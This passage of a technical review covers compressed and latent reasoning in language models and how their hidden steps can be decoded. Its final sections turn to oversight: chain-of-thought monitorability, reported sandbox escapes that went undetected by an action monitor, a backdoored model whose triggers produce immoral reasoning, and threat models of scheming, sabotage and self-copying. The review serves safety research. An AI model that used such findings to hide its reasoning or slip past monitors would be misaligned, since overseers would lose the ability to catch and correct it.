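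L = L_reconstruction + ‖sg(x) − e‖² + β ‖x − sg(e)‖²

where sg means that training treats the value as fixed. The second term moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's vector, and the third keeps the vector close to the entry. Unlike NCP-ArchPreview, which blends its codebook entries, the language model here writes the number of a single entry as if it were a word.

In the next stage, Su and colleagues add the 1,024 codes to the vocabulary of a Llama model and fine-tune it on mixed traces. For every training example, the program picks a random multiple of 16, up to 256, and replaces that many tokens from the start of the trace. The model thus sees some traces entirely in words and others with up to 16 codes. In an illustration with one code, the pens trace becomes

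"[code 417] Now, let's take away the 7 pens: 36 − 7 = 29."

The multiplication has disappeared, although a reader can guess it from the 36.

On seven mathematics tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 37.9% with codes and 33.4% with fully written traces, and the responses with codes were 11% shorter. Across three model sizes, the average reduction in length was 17%. Each code saves 15 tokens, so shortening Llama-3.1-8B's average response from 578.5 tokens to 513.7 takes about four codes. Those codes hide roughly 70 tokens of text, or about an eighth of the trace.

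Surprisingly, hiding part of the reasoning raised accuracy. Su and colleagues point out that their model pays more attention to numbers and operations, but they show this for only two questions. The written baseline was also fairly weak. It scored 80.1% on GSM8K, compared with 84.1% for the version with codes and the 86.2% that Xia and colleagues measured for the standard instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

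The remaining text is essential. When Su and colleagues replaced the whole trace with codes, the average score fell to 15.0%, close to the 9.6% for answering without reasoning. Introducing the codes gradually, as Coconut does with its latent tokens, gave 15.8%. Replacing random chunks throughout the trace gave 36.3%, so keeping some text matters more than where it is. Artificial logic problems are an exception. On ProsQA, where written traces barely help, GPT-2 scored 96.2% with codes, 18.7 points more than with a written trace, and its output shrank from 49 tokens to 11.

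Su and colleagues argue that their decoder reduces safety concerns because it can turn the codes back into readable text. But one choice among 1,024 entries carries only 10 bits. Zhao and colleagues measured an uncertainty of about 1.2 bits per token of a trace even for a strong language model, or about 20 bits for 16 tokens. The two-layer decoder is much weaker, so it must often fill in words that the code does not specify. It can produce a plausible step, but the numbers in it may be wrong.

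### Savings, accuracy and readable text

The figures below come from different models and tests, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Model and tests | Fewer tokens | Accuracy | Left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSkip | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 30% | 86.2% to 82.5% | Key words and equations |
| Supertokens | Three models, five tests | 8% | 64.2% to 64.4% | Everything |
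| LightThinker | Qwen2.5-7B, four tests | 15% | 62.9% to 62.8% | Everything, if logged |
| LightThinker | Llama-3.1-8B, four tests | 13% | 71.3% to 66.9% | Everything, if logged |
| Selective Latent Thinking | Qwen3-4B, four tests | 53% | 79.2% to 72.7% | Most numbers, some words |
| Token Assorted | Llama-3.1-8B, seven tests | 11% | 33.4% to 37.9% | Everything after the start |

LightThinker's benefit is larger than its row shows, because it also cuts the largest context by 70%. Supertokens have the best evidence on long traces from large models, but they save the least.

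Xie and colleagues provide the only direct comparison with deletion. On Qwen3-4B, TokenSkip and Selective Latent Thinking with an adjusted threshold both averaged 73.5% accuracy, using 40.1 and 34.4 tokens respectively. TokenSkip was 3 points better on GSM-Hard and 2 points worse on GSM8K. The difference in length could disappear if the 34.4 tokens don't include the vectors. On these short traces, vectors gained little or nothing over deleting words, and deletion leaves every token that the model builds on visible.

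The two methods can also be combined. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on traces that TokenSkip had already shortened by removing less important words. Full traces averaged 280 tokens, with 84.9% accuracy. TokenSkip alone reduced the average to 164 tokens, with 80.1% accuracy, and the combination cut that length by about half again, to 80 tokens, with 75.6% accuracy.

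## Reading compressed steps back as text

A trace shortened by TokenSkip is still readable text, but a vector has to be converted to text first. The Large Concept Model (LCM) can do this with the decoder that came with SONAR, its sentence-embedding space. For other models, researchers have reused a decoder on hidden states it was not trained on, trained a decoder afterwards, or compared latent tokens with the model's vocabulary. All of these methods produce text, but it is harder to check whether the text matches the vector.

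### Decoding the LCM's predictions

Barrault and colleagues say the LCM's advantages include more readable long texts and easier local editing by the user. However, SONAR's reconstruction scores come from the vectors of real sentences, so they don't show how accurately the decoder renders predicted vectors.

One way to measure what decoding changes is to encode the decoded sentence again and see how far it has moved from the prediction x̂:

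gap = ‖x̂ − encode(decode(x̂))‖

In the earlier example, "She took the train" was at (1, 0), "She stayed at home" at (−1, 0), and the squared-error model predicted (0, 0). If the decoder turns that prediction into "She took the train", the gap is 1.

Barrault and colleagues report a round-trip distance from the re-encoded text to the true next sentence, rather than to the prediction. This still gives a lower limit for the gap between the prediction and the re-encoded text, because decoding must move a vector at least as far as its distance from the true sentence changes. For the squared-error model on C4, the average gap is at least 0.261 − 0.204 = 0.057, more than a quarter of the model's average distance from the true sentence. For the two-tower diffusion model, the limit is only 0.004. This is weak evidence that the gap is small, since decoding could move a vector a long way and leave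 it equally far from the true sentence.

The gap also needs a baseline, because even the vector of a real sentence moves a little when the decoder picks a synonym. Only a larger gap suggests an invalid prediction. A small gap doesn't prove that the text is accurate. If the vectors for "36 − 7 = 28" and "36 − 7 = 29" are close together, the decoder can change the number while barely changing the vector.

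Without such a measurement, a reader may never notice an invalid vector. The decoder is a language model that learned to write from the vectors of real sentences. Given any vector, it computes probabilities for the next token and the program picks one, and it has no output that means "no sentence matches this vector". A reader could tell that V-LCM's building "walking near the corner of a street" was an error because it made no sense, but would not have noticed a wrong sentence that made sense. The LCM's low fluency scores suggest that bad vectors sometimes produce clumsy text, but fluent text is not evidence of a good vector.

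The models built by Hwang and colleagues can continue either from a predicted vector or from its decoded text after re-encoding, and comparing the two gives a practical measure of the gap between the vectors and the text. With semantic vectors, which encode the wording of a step, accuracy on GSM8K was 29.6% when the model continued from the vectors and 38.9% when it continued from the text. The decoder had removed errors that lowered accuracy, so someone reading the decoded steps of a model that continued from vectors would have missed part of what was going wrong. On the planning task, one kind of contextual vector did better than the text, with 80.8% accuracy against 76.3%. Those vectors may have held useful information that the sentences left out, as Qiu et al. found with video, but the test had only 380 problems, so the difference could be due to chance.

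### SentenceLens: decoding the layers in between

SentenceLens, also from Hwang and colleagues, shows a prediction as text before the sentence-level model has finished computing it. It passes the hidden state from an intermediate layer to the trained sentence decoder, which turns it into a sentence.

In Hwang and colleagues' main example, a 36-layer GPT-2 model has to choose why a hungry person would go fishing, from options that include having fun and catching fish. As the model predicts its first step, layer 19 decodes to a sentence about eating and energy levels, and layer 22 to one about hungry people trying to relieve their hunger. The top layer decodes to a statement that a hungry person is probably doing something that requires food. The researchers see this as a gradual shift in conceptual focus.

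The later steps are less convincing. The top-layer sentences for steps two to four describe fishing first as an activity for people who enjoy the outdoors, then twice as recreation, once "for fun". Those sentences support "have fun", but the model answered "catching fish". The sentences that fit its answer, about fish as a direct source of food, came from layers 9 and 21 while the model was computing the fourth step. Someone who read only the top-layer sentences would probably have predicted "have fun". Reading every layer would not have settled the question, because the 180 sentences (36 layers for each of five steps) include support for both options.

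The decoder works on the vectors it was built for. When Hwang and colleagues encoded unseen reasoning steps as semantic vectors, the decoder reproduced 98.5% of the steps from GSM8K word for word, and all of those from the logic and planning tasks. The fishing example uses contextual vectors, from which the decoder learned to write the next reasoning step, so it may supply some of that step itself. It also was not trained on hidden states from intermediate layers, which may be organized differently from the final ones.

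The only quantitative check on the decoded reasoning is a rating by GPT-4o, which scored the finished steps from 1 to 5 for relevance, fluency, conciseness, soundness and interpretability. Most scores were above 3 but below those of a model trained to write its reasoning, and soundness was weakest. The ratings measure how good the text is as an explanation and can't show whether it matches the vector, since an accurate readout of an unsound step would also score badly. The check did not cover the intermediate layers.

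### Heima: a decoder trained afterwards

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking*, trained decoders for a model that had already learned to reason without words. They started from LLaVA-CoT, an 11-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images by first writing a summary of the task, a caption for the image and a line of reasoning. Their model, Heima, replaces each of these three stages with a single "thinking token", introduced one stage at a time during training. Each token is a new vocabulary entry that is identical for every question, so anything specific to the question has to be in the hidden states at that position.

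Heima averaged 58.0% on six tests, compared with 61.1% for LLaVA-CoT and 52.1% for the Llama model on which both are built. On MMStar, a general test, the average output fell from 181 tokens to 12.8, including the answer. Results were worst in mathematics. On MathVista, the output shrank to 6% of its former length, and accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.6%, below the original Llama's 50.3%. Using 2 to 32 thinking tokens per stage instead of one lowered the six-test average to between 56.2% and 57.1%.

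To read the thinking tokens, *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking* trains three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one per stage. Each copy receives the question and the thinking token's top-layer hidden state, but not the image, and learns to write the text that the token replaced. The paper compares the output with the original text for 4,300 held-out examples in three ways. METEOR measures word overlap and gives credit for synonyms, BERTScore compares vectors of the words, and GPT-4o rates the similarity from 1 to 5.

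| Stage | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 15.9 | 40.1 | 41.6 | 73.4 | 4.1 |
| Caption | 12.8 | 35.5 | 37.9 | 71.4 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | 11.2 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 66.6 | 3.2 |

Shen, Wang and colleagues conclude that the decoders reconstruct all three stages effectively, but the captions score below 3 on the paper's own rating scale. A 3 means that the texts share key elements, but the reconstruction contains significant factual errors or omits important details.

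### How much the decoder could have guessed

The decoder is given the question, and the summary restates it, so the highest scores in the table are the least informative. Shen, Wang and colleagues attribute these scores mainly to the question.

Captions are a better test, because the decoder has no other access to the image. In the published example, the caption decoder describes a modern sports car with a black exterior and a logo made of a cross and a circle, and the reasoning decoder identifies a BMW. Some of this probably came from the hidden state, since the colour of a car is hard to infer from a question about it. But "sleek, modern sports car" would fit many photographs, and a decoder can also gain overlap by learning the stock phrases that usually begin such captions.

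A capable language model can also guess the reasoning stage from the answer, which the hidden state may already contain by the time Heima reaches its last thinking token. Given the question and the word "BMW", the language model can write a plausible argument connecting them, whether or not Heima reasoned that way.

A question-only control would settle how much the vector contributes. It requires a second decoder with the same training, but with one constant vector in place of every hidden state. The contribution of the real vector, in bits per token of a trace with n tokens, is then

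gain = (1/n) · [ log₂ p(trace | question, vector) − log₂ p(trace | question) ]

If the ordinary decoder gives the word "black" a probability of 0.8 and the question-only decoder gives it 0.2, the vector has contributed two bits to that word. If the gain for the whole trace is close to zero, the decoder is guessing from the question. A further control, using a decoder given the question and the answer but no hidden state, would expose arguments made up to fit the answer. The January 2025 version of *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking* reports neither control, so its scores are an upper limit on what the thinking tokens contribute.

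The same doubt applies to *Token Assorted*, whose decoder also receives the question. C-MTP avoids it because the program picks the words before it forms the latent token, so the program can log the words without a decoder.

### Checking a guess by encoding it

If the encoder is available, it can be used to correct a decoder's guesses. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2text, which recovers text from vectors that were made for search and have no decoder. A trained model first guesses the text from the vector. The program then encodes the guess, and a second model revises it using the difference between the guess's vector and the target. After many rounds of revision, Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. The first guesses were usually poor, and longer passages were much harder to recover.

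Vec2text in effect uses the gap described in the LCM section as a guide, revising the text until the gap is small. This limits guessing, since a fluent but wrong passage usually has the wrong vector. The method needs access to the encoder, at least as a service that returns vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that requirement by translating vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one, without matching pairs of texts. The translation is accurate enough to reveal some of what the documents were about.

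Neither method applies directly to Heima's hidden states or CODI's latent tokens. A search vector encodes some text, so there is a correct text to recover. A CODI latent token need not correspond to any particular sentence, and no encoder turns a candidate sentence into such a token.

### Projecting latent tokens onto the vocabulary

The most common readout for latent tokens needs no new decoder. A language model already has a matrix W that turns its final hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to another hidden state h:

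scores = W h

The readout for each latent token is a list of the tokens with the highest scores. For the pens problem, "36" would ideally appear near the top of one of these lists. Because the readout is a list of separate tokens rather than a sentence, it leaves little room for the invented content that an 8-billion-parameter decoder could add.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that the logit lens assumes hidden states are in the format the output layer expects, which intermediate layers may not use. That matters less for CODI and Coconut, whose latent tokens come from the final layer. The review also objects that the decoded tokens show at most what someone could recover from the hidden state, not what the model did with it, and this still applies to both.

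In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. On three-step problems, the model stored the two intermediate results in the third and fifth of its six latent tokens.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) searched for complete solutions to 1,194 GSM8K-Aug problems in the latent tokens of Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for each latent token. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top-ranked tokens at three successive points in Coconut's latent reasoning were 30, 40 and 70, which are the minutes she spends on crosswords, on sudokus and in total.

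A program then checked whether every step of a known correct solution was present, with the inputs to each calculation appearing before its result. It ignored arithmetic operators because the latent tokens rarely contained them. For problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the program found a full solution 65% of the time, or 93% if numbers from the question also counted as inputs. The other three models mostly stored results without inputs. The program found full solutions for 65% to 71% of their correct answers when the question's numbers counted as inputs, but only 8% to 17% when they didn't.

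Allowing those numbers is reasonable because the model can attend to the question, but it makes a match easier. As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions of the same length from other problems, and found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time. This rules out ten tokens per position matching almost anything. But the baseline is fairly easy to beat, since a solution to another problem has mostly different numbers and a different answer. A wrong solution built from the same question's numbers would be a harder test.

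The program also found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. In these cases, the model encoded a wrong solution more strongly than the right one, and a reader without the answer key would have to choose between them. The top ten also give an incomplete view of CODI on Llama, where it took the top 5,000 to reach 90% of the probability. In the other three models, the top ten typically held at least that share.

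### Reading steps without the answer key

To read a trace without knowing the solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the highest-ranked whole number at each latent token as the result of a step. They list the calculations that could have produced it and test them by changing the question. In the pens problem, 36 could come from 3 × 12 or 29 + 7. If the question changes to boxes of 13 pens, a latent token that holds 3 × 12 should decode to 39. They run three such tests on each candidate step. Their program then works backwards from the answer to assemble the confirmed steps into a trace.

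When Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, this produced a full trace in 93% of problems if each step had to pass one test, 84% with two and 67% with all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 points lower, so a missing trace suggests that the answer may be wrong. Model size made little difference for CODI, but Coconut did up to 49 points worse on Llama than on GPT-2. The experiment covered only 460 problems, because each number had to be unique and fit into a single token. Larger numbers often take several tokens, which a projection onto single vocabulary entries can't show properly.

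Intermediate results are also harder to recover from longer chains of calculation. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used an artificial task in which a model repeatedly applies a formula to a small set of whole numbers. Each problem has only one valid sequence of results, so they could measure the probability that the logit lens assigns to the correct result at each position. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, CODI's intermediate results could be recovered for chains of fewer than three steps. In longer chains, the middle results could not be recovered, and the model worked out the last step only when it wrote the answer. The model may have found a shortcut, or it may have stored the middle results in a form that these methods miss.

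There is much less evidence for CoLaR. Its latent tokens are sums of token embeddings, so the natural readout is to find the embeddings with the most similar direction. If s embeddings have equal lengths and are uncorrelated, their sum has a cosine similarity of 1/√s with each of them. That is 0.71 for groups of two and 0.45 for groups of five, while the similarity between two unrelated vectors of 2,048 numbers is typically within a few hundredths of zero. The tokens, though not their order, should therefore be recoverable in principle, but real embeddings don't meet these assumptions exactly. Tan and colleagues showed a match with the written trace for only one problem, which doesn't establish how often the readout works or whether it still works when the model's prediction is a blend.

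### Changing the vector to test the readout

The evidence so far concerns whether the right text or number can be recovered from a vector. A causal test changes the vector and checks whether the answer changes as the decoded text predicts, as in the earlier example of replacing 36 with 40. The usual technique is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. For example, copying the state from a problem with 4 boxes of 10 pens should change the answer to 33. If the model gives that answer, this is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which could also result from damaging the vector.

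The table shows how far each readout has been tested.

| Readout | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence of recovery | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR's decoder in the LCM | Predicted sentence vector | Sentence | Distance of re-encoded text from the true next sentence | None |
| SentenceLens | Hidden state at any layer | Sentence | Examples, and ratings of finished steps | None |
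| Heima's decoders | Question and hidden state | Paragraph | Similarity to the original trace | None |
| Vocabulary projection, Coconut | Latent token | List of tokens | Known solutions found, and edited questions | None |
| Vocabulary projection, CODI | Latent token | List of tokens | Known solutions found, and edited questions | Patching |
| Nearest embeddings, CoLaR | Latent token | List of tokens | One example | None |

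Only the CODI readout has passed more than a recovery test. Cywinski and colleagues patched its latent tokens, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the result as confirming that the model depends on the stored intermediate results. That result covers one small model and arithmetic problems with a regular structure. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's own edits change the question instead of the vector. These edits show that the readout follows the calculation, but the model could compute an intermediate result such as 39 in a latent token and still reach its answer by another route. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they don't claim that the model uses the traces they find.

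Heima would be awkward to test causally because its decoders read top-layer hidden states. In an ordinary transformer, later positions attend to hidden states from below the top layer, and the top-layer state is used only to choose the next token. After each of the first two thinking tokens, the next token is another thinking token. Changing the top-layer states at those positions would therefore leave the answer the same, even if it changed the decoded caption. A causal test would have to change the lower layers as well and then check that the decoded text changed with them.

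Sentence-level models are the easiest to test because they have an encoder. A researcher could decode the vector for "3 × 12 = 36", change 36 to 40 in the text, encode the new sentence and let the model continue. Hwang and colleagues' model, which reasons with semantic vectors, already takes re-encoded sentences as input at every step, so the test would require no further training.

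## Whether decoded steps show what the model used

Whether a model depends on the steps a person can read matters most when the model may be deceiving people. A human or AI overseer can catch a harmful plan early only if part of it is readable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), calls this property monitorability, meaning how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

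### Why a long plan needs written steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading traces on the structure of the transformer. In a token-level model, only the chosen token returns from the top layer to the bottom, so a chain with more consecutive steps than the model has layers has to pass through the text. If each of 32 layers performs one step, a plan with 100 consecutive steps takes four passes, with at least three written tokens in between.

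This guarantees that the model writes something, but not that a person can understand it. Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from human text to use words in their ordinary senses, so by default people can follow the trace. Traces have contained statements as plain as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Models may write such things because they need to, or only because they tend to. Need is a firmer basis for oversight, since further training could remove a tendency.

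OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning traces could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, which is a reason to be cautious about compressing them.

Coconut and CODI let a model reason in latent tokens instead of written steps, and these tokens can continue a chain of any length. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

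### The case for sentence-level models

Sentence-level models also predict vectors, but they have a decoder. One can therefore argue that they remain open to oversight, from three premises:

1. Every step decodes to text.
2. The text contains what later steps use.
3. Little planning fits between two readable steps.

If all three hold, a long plan has to appear in the decoded sentences.

The first premise holds for the Large Concept Model (LCM) and for Hwang and colleagues' models, but it is easy to satisfy. SONAR's decoder, for example, writes a sentence for any vector, good or bad. SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI, adds a decoder during training that has to reconstruct each written step from the matching latent token. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov trained SIM-CoT on everyday-knowledge questions in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026). The decoder produced the same empty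 pattern, beginning with "People", for every latent token, so a reader could learn nothing from the decoded steps.

### What later steps can draw on

The second premise depends on what the model receives as its next input. The LCM continues from its predicted vectors:

x̂_(k+1) = f(question, x̂_1, …, x̂_k)

The decoded sentence t_k is a by-product. Someone could delete every decoded sentence before the answer, and the model would still reach the same answer. Hwang and colleagues' Discretized mode instead encodes each sentence again:

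x̂_(k+1) = f(question, encode(t_1), …, encode(t_k))

Here, if two different vectors decode to the same sentence, the model continues in exactly the same way from both, because decoding discards any difference between them.

The vectors could otherwise carry a lot of extra information. A vector of SONAR's size has room in principle for about 965 tokens, while a typical sentence has about 20. A model could not use all of that room reliably, because small errors would corrupt the contents, but it could still fit a harmless sentence and much more. In practice, Qiu et al. found that video vectors held useful details that their decoded captions lacked.

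Even with re-encoding, later positions can attend to earlier hidden states, which may include intermediate results that the model never wrote down. But those results can only move up through the layers, so a chain of reasoning has to pass through a sentence to continue beyond the top layer. Re-encoding therefore gives a sentence-level model the same protection that Korbak and colleagues describe for token-level models. The LCM lacks this protection. CALM and Cola2, like models that re-encode, continue from their decoded text.

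Even re-encoded text could carry meanings that a reader misses. "She took the train" and "She caught the train" mean the same thing to a person, but their vectors differ slightly, and the next step could in principle depend on the difference. SONAR's training pulls the vectors of paraphrases together, which should reduce such differences without eliminating them. An experimenter could test whether the remaining differences matter by paraphrasing each sentence before encoding it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a token-level model could likewise use words in senses people cannot decode. They think models use words in their ordinary senses by default, but that much more reinforcement learning on final answers could weaken this tendency.

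The text may also be accurate but incomplete. Korbak and colleagues point out that a trace can contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stays in the hidden states.

### How much planning fits between sentences

Models that predict larger units run more computation between readable outputs. Llama-3.1-8B runs 32 layers between one token and the next, while the 7-billion-parameter LCM, with its 40 denoising steps, runs 565 layers between one readable sentence and the next. Llama runs a similar number of layers to write a 20-token sentence, but it produces a readable token after every 32.

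An overseer could decode the LCM's estimate after every denoising step, because each estimate is a SONAR vector. But the early estimates are averages over many possible sentences and may not decode to anything useful.

Sentence-level models can be shallower than this. The ones Hwang and colleagues built from GPT-2 Small run 12 layers per step, fewer than Llama runs per token. With re-encoding, the third premise is about as plausible as it is for a token-level model. Without it, ten sentences form an unbroken chain of 120 layers, so the third premise fails along with the second.

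Nobody knows how many layers a deceptive plan would require. The best evidence on how much a model can do between readable points comes from token-level models, and that evidence has changed quickly. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

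AISI announced these results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI had models answer mathematics problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. These results make it harder to assume that a model can do only trivial reasoning between two readable points, although both figures are estimates of difficulty and solving a competition problem isn't the same as planning a deception.

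Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a written trace when the base model has lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes also help. They call the ability to reason without a trace an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs some of its layers repeatedly. If so, it adds layers between readable points, as the LCM's denoiser does.

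### Written traces as a standard

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models were surprisingly bad at controlling their traces and that more post-training quickly made them worse. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase this control. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the effect depends on the kind of training.

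AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. As ifeng notes, these models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often something similar happens in ordinary use.

An overseer who can't read a model's reasoning at all has to rely on its actions or hidden states. AISI tested a monitor that saw only the actions of models trying to escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did attempt to escape, it got out undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring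 useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning.

Compressing a reasoning trace can make it harder to monitor, even when the trace is still in words. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a model that became less monitorable because its trace had been shortened. They trained it further with a reward for traces that carry more information about the model's own output, and monitorability improved. The reward uses no labels and no monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy the system that checks it. This method may help with shortened text, but latent tokens have no text to reward.

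### Monitoring models that compress their traces

In the most direct comparison, Ferreira and colleagues added a hint to each question, such as a user's guess. The hint always gave the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the hint had changed the answer.

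All the models were based on Llama-3.2-1B. CODI and SIM-CoT largely ignored hints at first, so Ferreira and colleagues trained every model to use them. The table gives AUROC for language models trained as monitors. AUROC is the probability that a monitor rates a random case of hint reliance as more suspicious than a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The figures were calculated from the published scores on unfamiliar questions and the published changes from familiar ones.

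| Model | What the monitor reads | School mathematics | Everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written trace | Trace and answer | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| No reasoning | Answer | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| CODI | Vocabulary readout | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| SIM-CoT | Vocabulary readout | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder's text | 0.83 | 0.80 |

In mathematics, written traces often showed that the model had relied on the hint. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. In the pens problem, for example, the trace would end in 35 but the answer would be 29. Projecting the latent tokens onto the vocabulary recovered most of the same advantage in detecting hint reliance. SIM-CoT's own decoder recovered little of it, although training had tied each latent token to a written step.

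Written reasoning helped much less on everyday knowledge, where a model can find plausible support for almost any answer. When Ferreira and colleagues created an obvious mismatch by replacing the traces in hint cases with traces from other questions, the score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Ferreira and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the models' hidden states at the answer. In mathematics, the probes scored 0.90 or 0.91 for every model. On everyday knowledge, they scored between 0.78 and 0.94, but for SIM-CoT the score dropped to 0.53 on a second set of questions, barely better than guessing. They conclude that how well the reasoning could be monitored depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words.

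The experiment shows that overseers can detect a shortcut in a small model, but it doesn't show whether they would detect a plan that needs many latent steps. Following a hint takes hardly any reasoning, since the model without reasoning solved 25.3% of the mathematics problems without a hint and 99.6% with one.

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) comes closer to deception. Ramjee trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, in the style of Coconut, on social situations with moral and immoral lines of reasoning. One trigger in the prompt was paired with immoral reasoning but a moral answer. Adding a second trigger made the answer immoral too. With the first trigger alone, 91.7% of the answers were moral, compared with 94.2% without triggers and 12.4% with both.

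Ramjee trained a probe to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, then tested it on prompts with only the first trigger or neither. The probe was right 89.4% of the time at the first latent token, but only 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee interprets this drop as a sign that the model forms a harmful plan early and then suppresses it.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to recognize traces of the first trigger in the hidden states, since only one side of each comparison contains that trigger. Those traces would also fade over time. The second trigger shows that the hidden states could lead to a harmful answer, but not that the model was reasoning towards one when its answer was moral. A control with a trigger that changes nothing would help separate the two explanations.

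We know of no comparable test of a sentence-level model. Hwang and colleagues' models would suit such a test because they can run with or without re-encoding. If a monitor that read the decoded steps did worse without re-encoding, that would be direct evidence that the second premise matters.

### What could replace readable steps

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, consider it before adopting a new architecture, and publish the decision if they release the model. They do not propose a ban on latent reasoning, and they suggest that hybrids of words and latent computation might keep some of the reasoning visible. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, has since warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

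Other researchers expect new tools to make up for the missing text. Su and colleagues argue that a decoder reduces the safety concern about their codes. Ramjee points out that a probe can detect a dangerous state without anyone interpreting that state, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest reserving some latent tokens for monitoring and training them directly for it. So far, the successful probes have needed labelled examples of the behaviour they detect, and in both experiments the researchers had planted that behaviour. An overseer looking for an unknown plan has no such examples. Ferreira and colleagues also leave open whether these signals would survive reinforcement learning.

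A more basic objection is that a model may be able to scheme without explicit steps. Training could give a model a habit of misleading people in certain situations, which it could act on in a single pass. Reading the steps would then not reveal the scheming in either token-level or sentence-level models. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, but think many of the worst, such as sabotage or a model copying itself to another computer, probably require planning ahead and avoiding detection. If they are right, re-encoding is worth the extra computation, though less so as models learn to do more between sentences.
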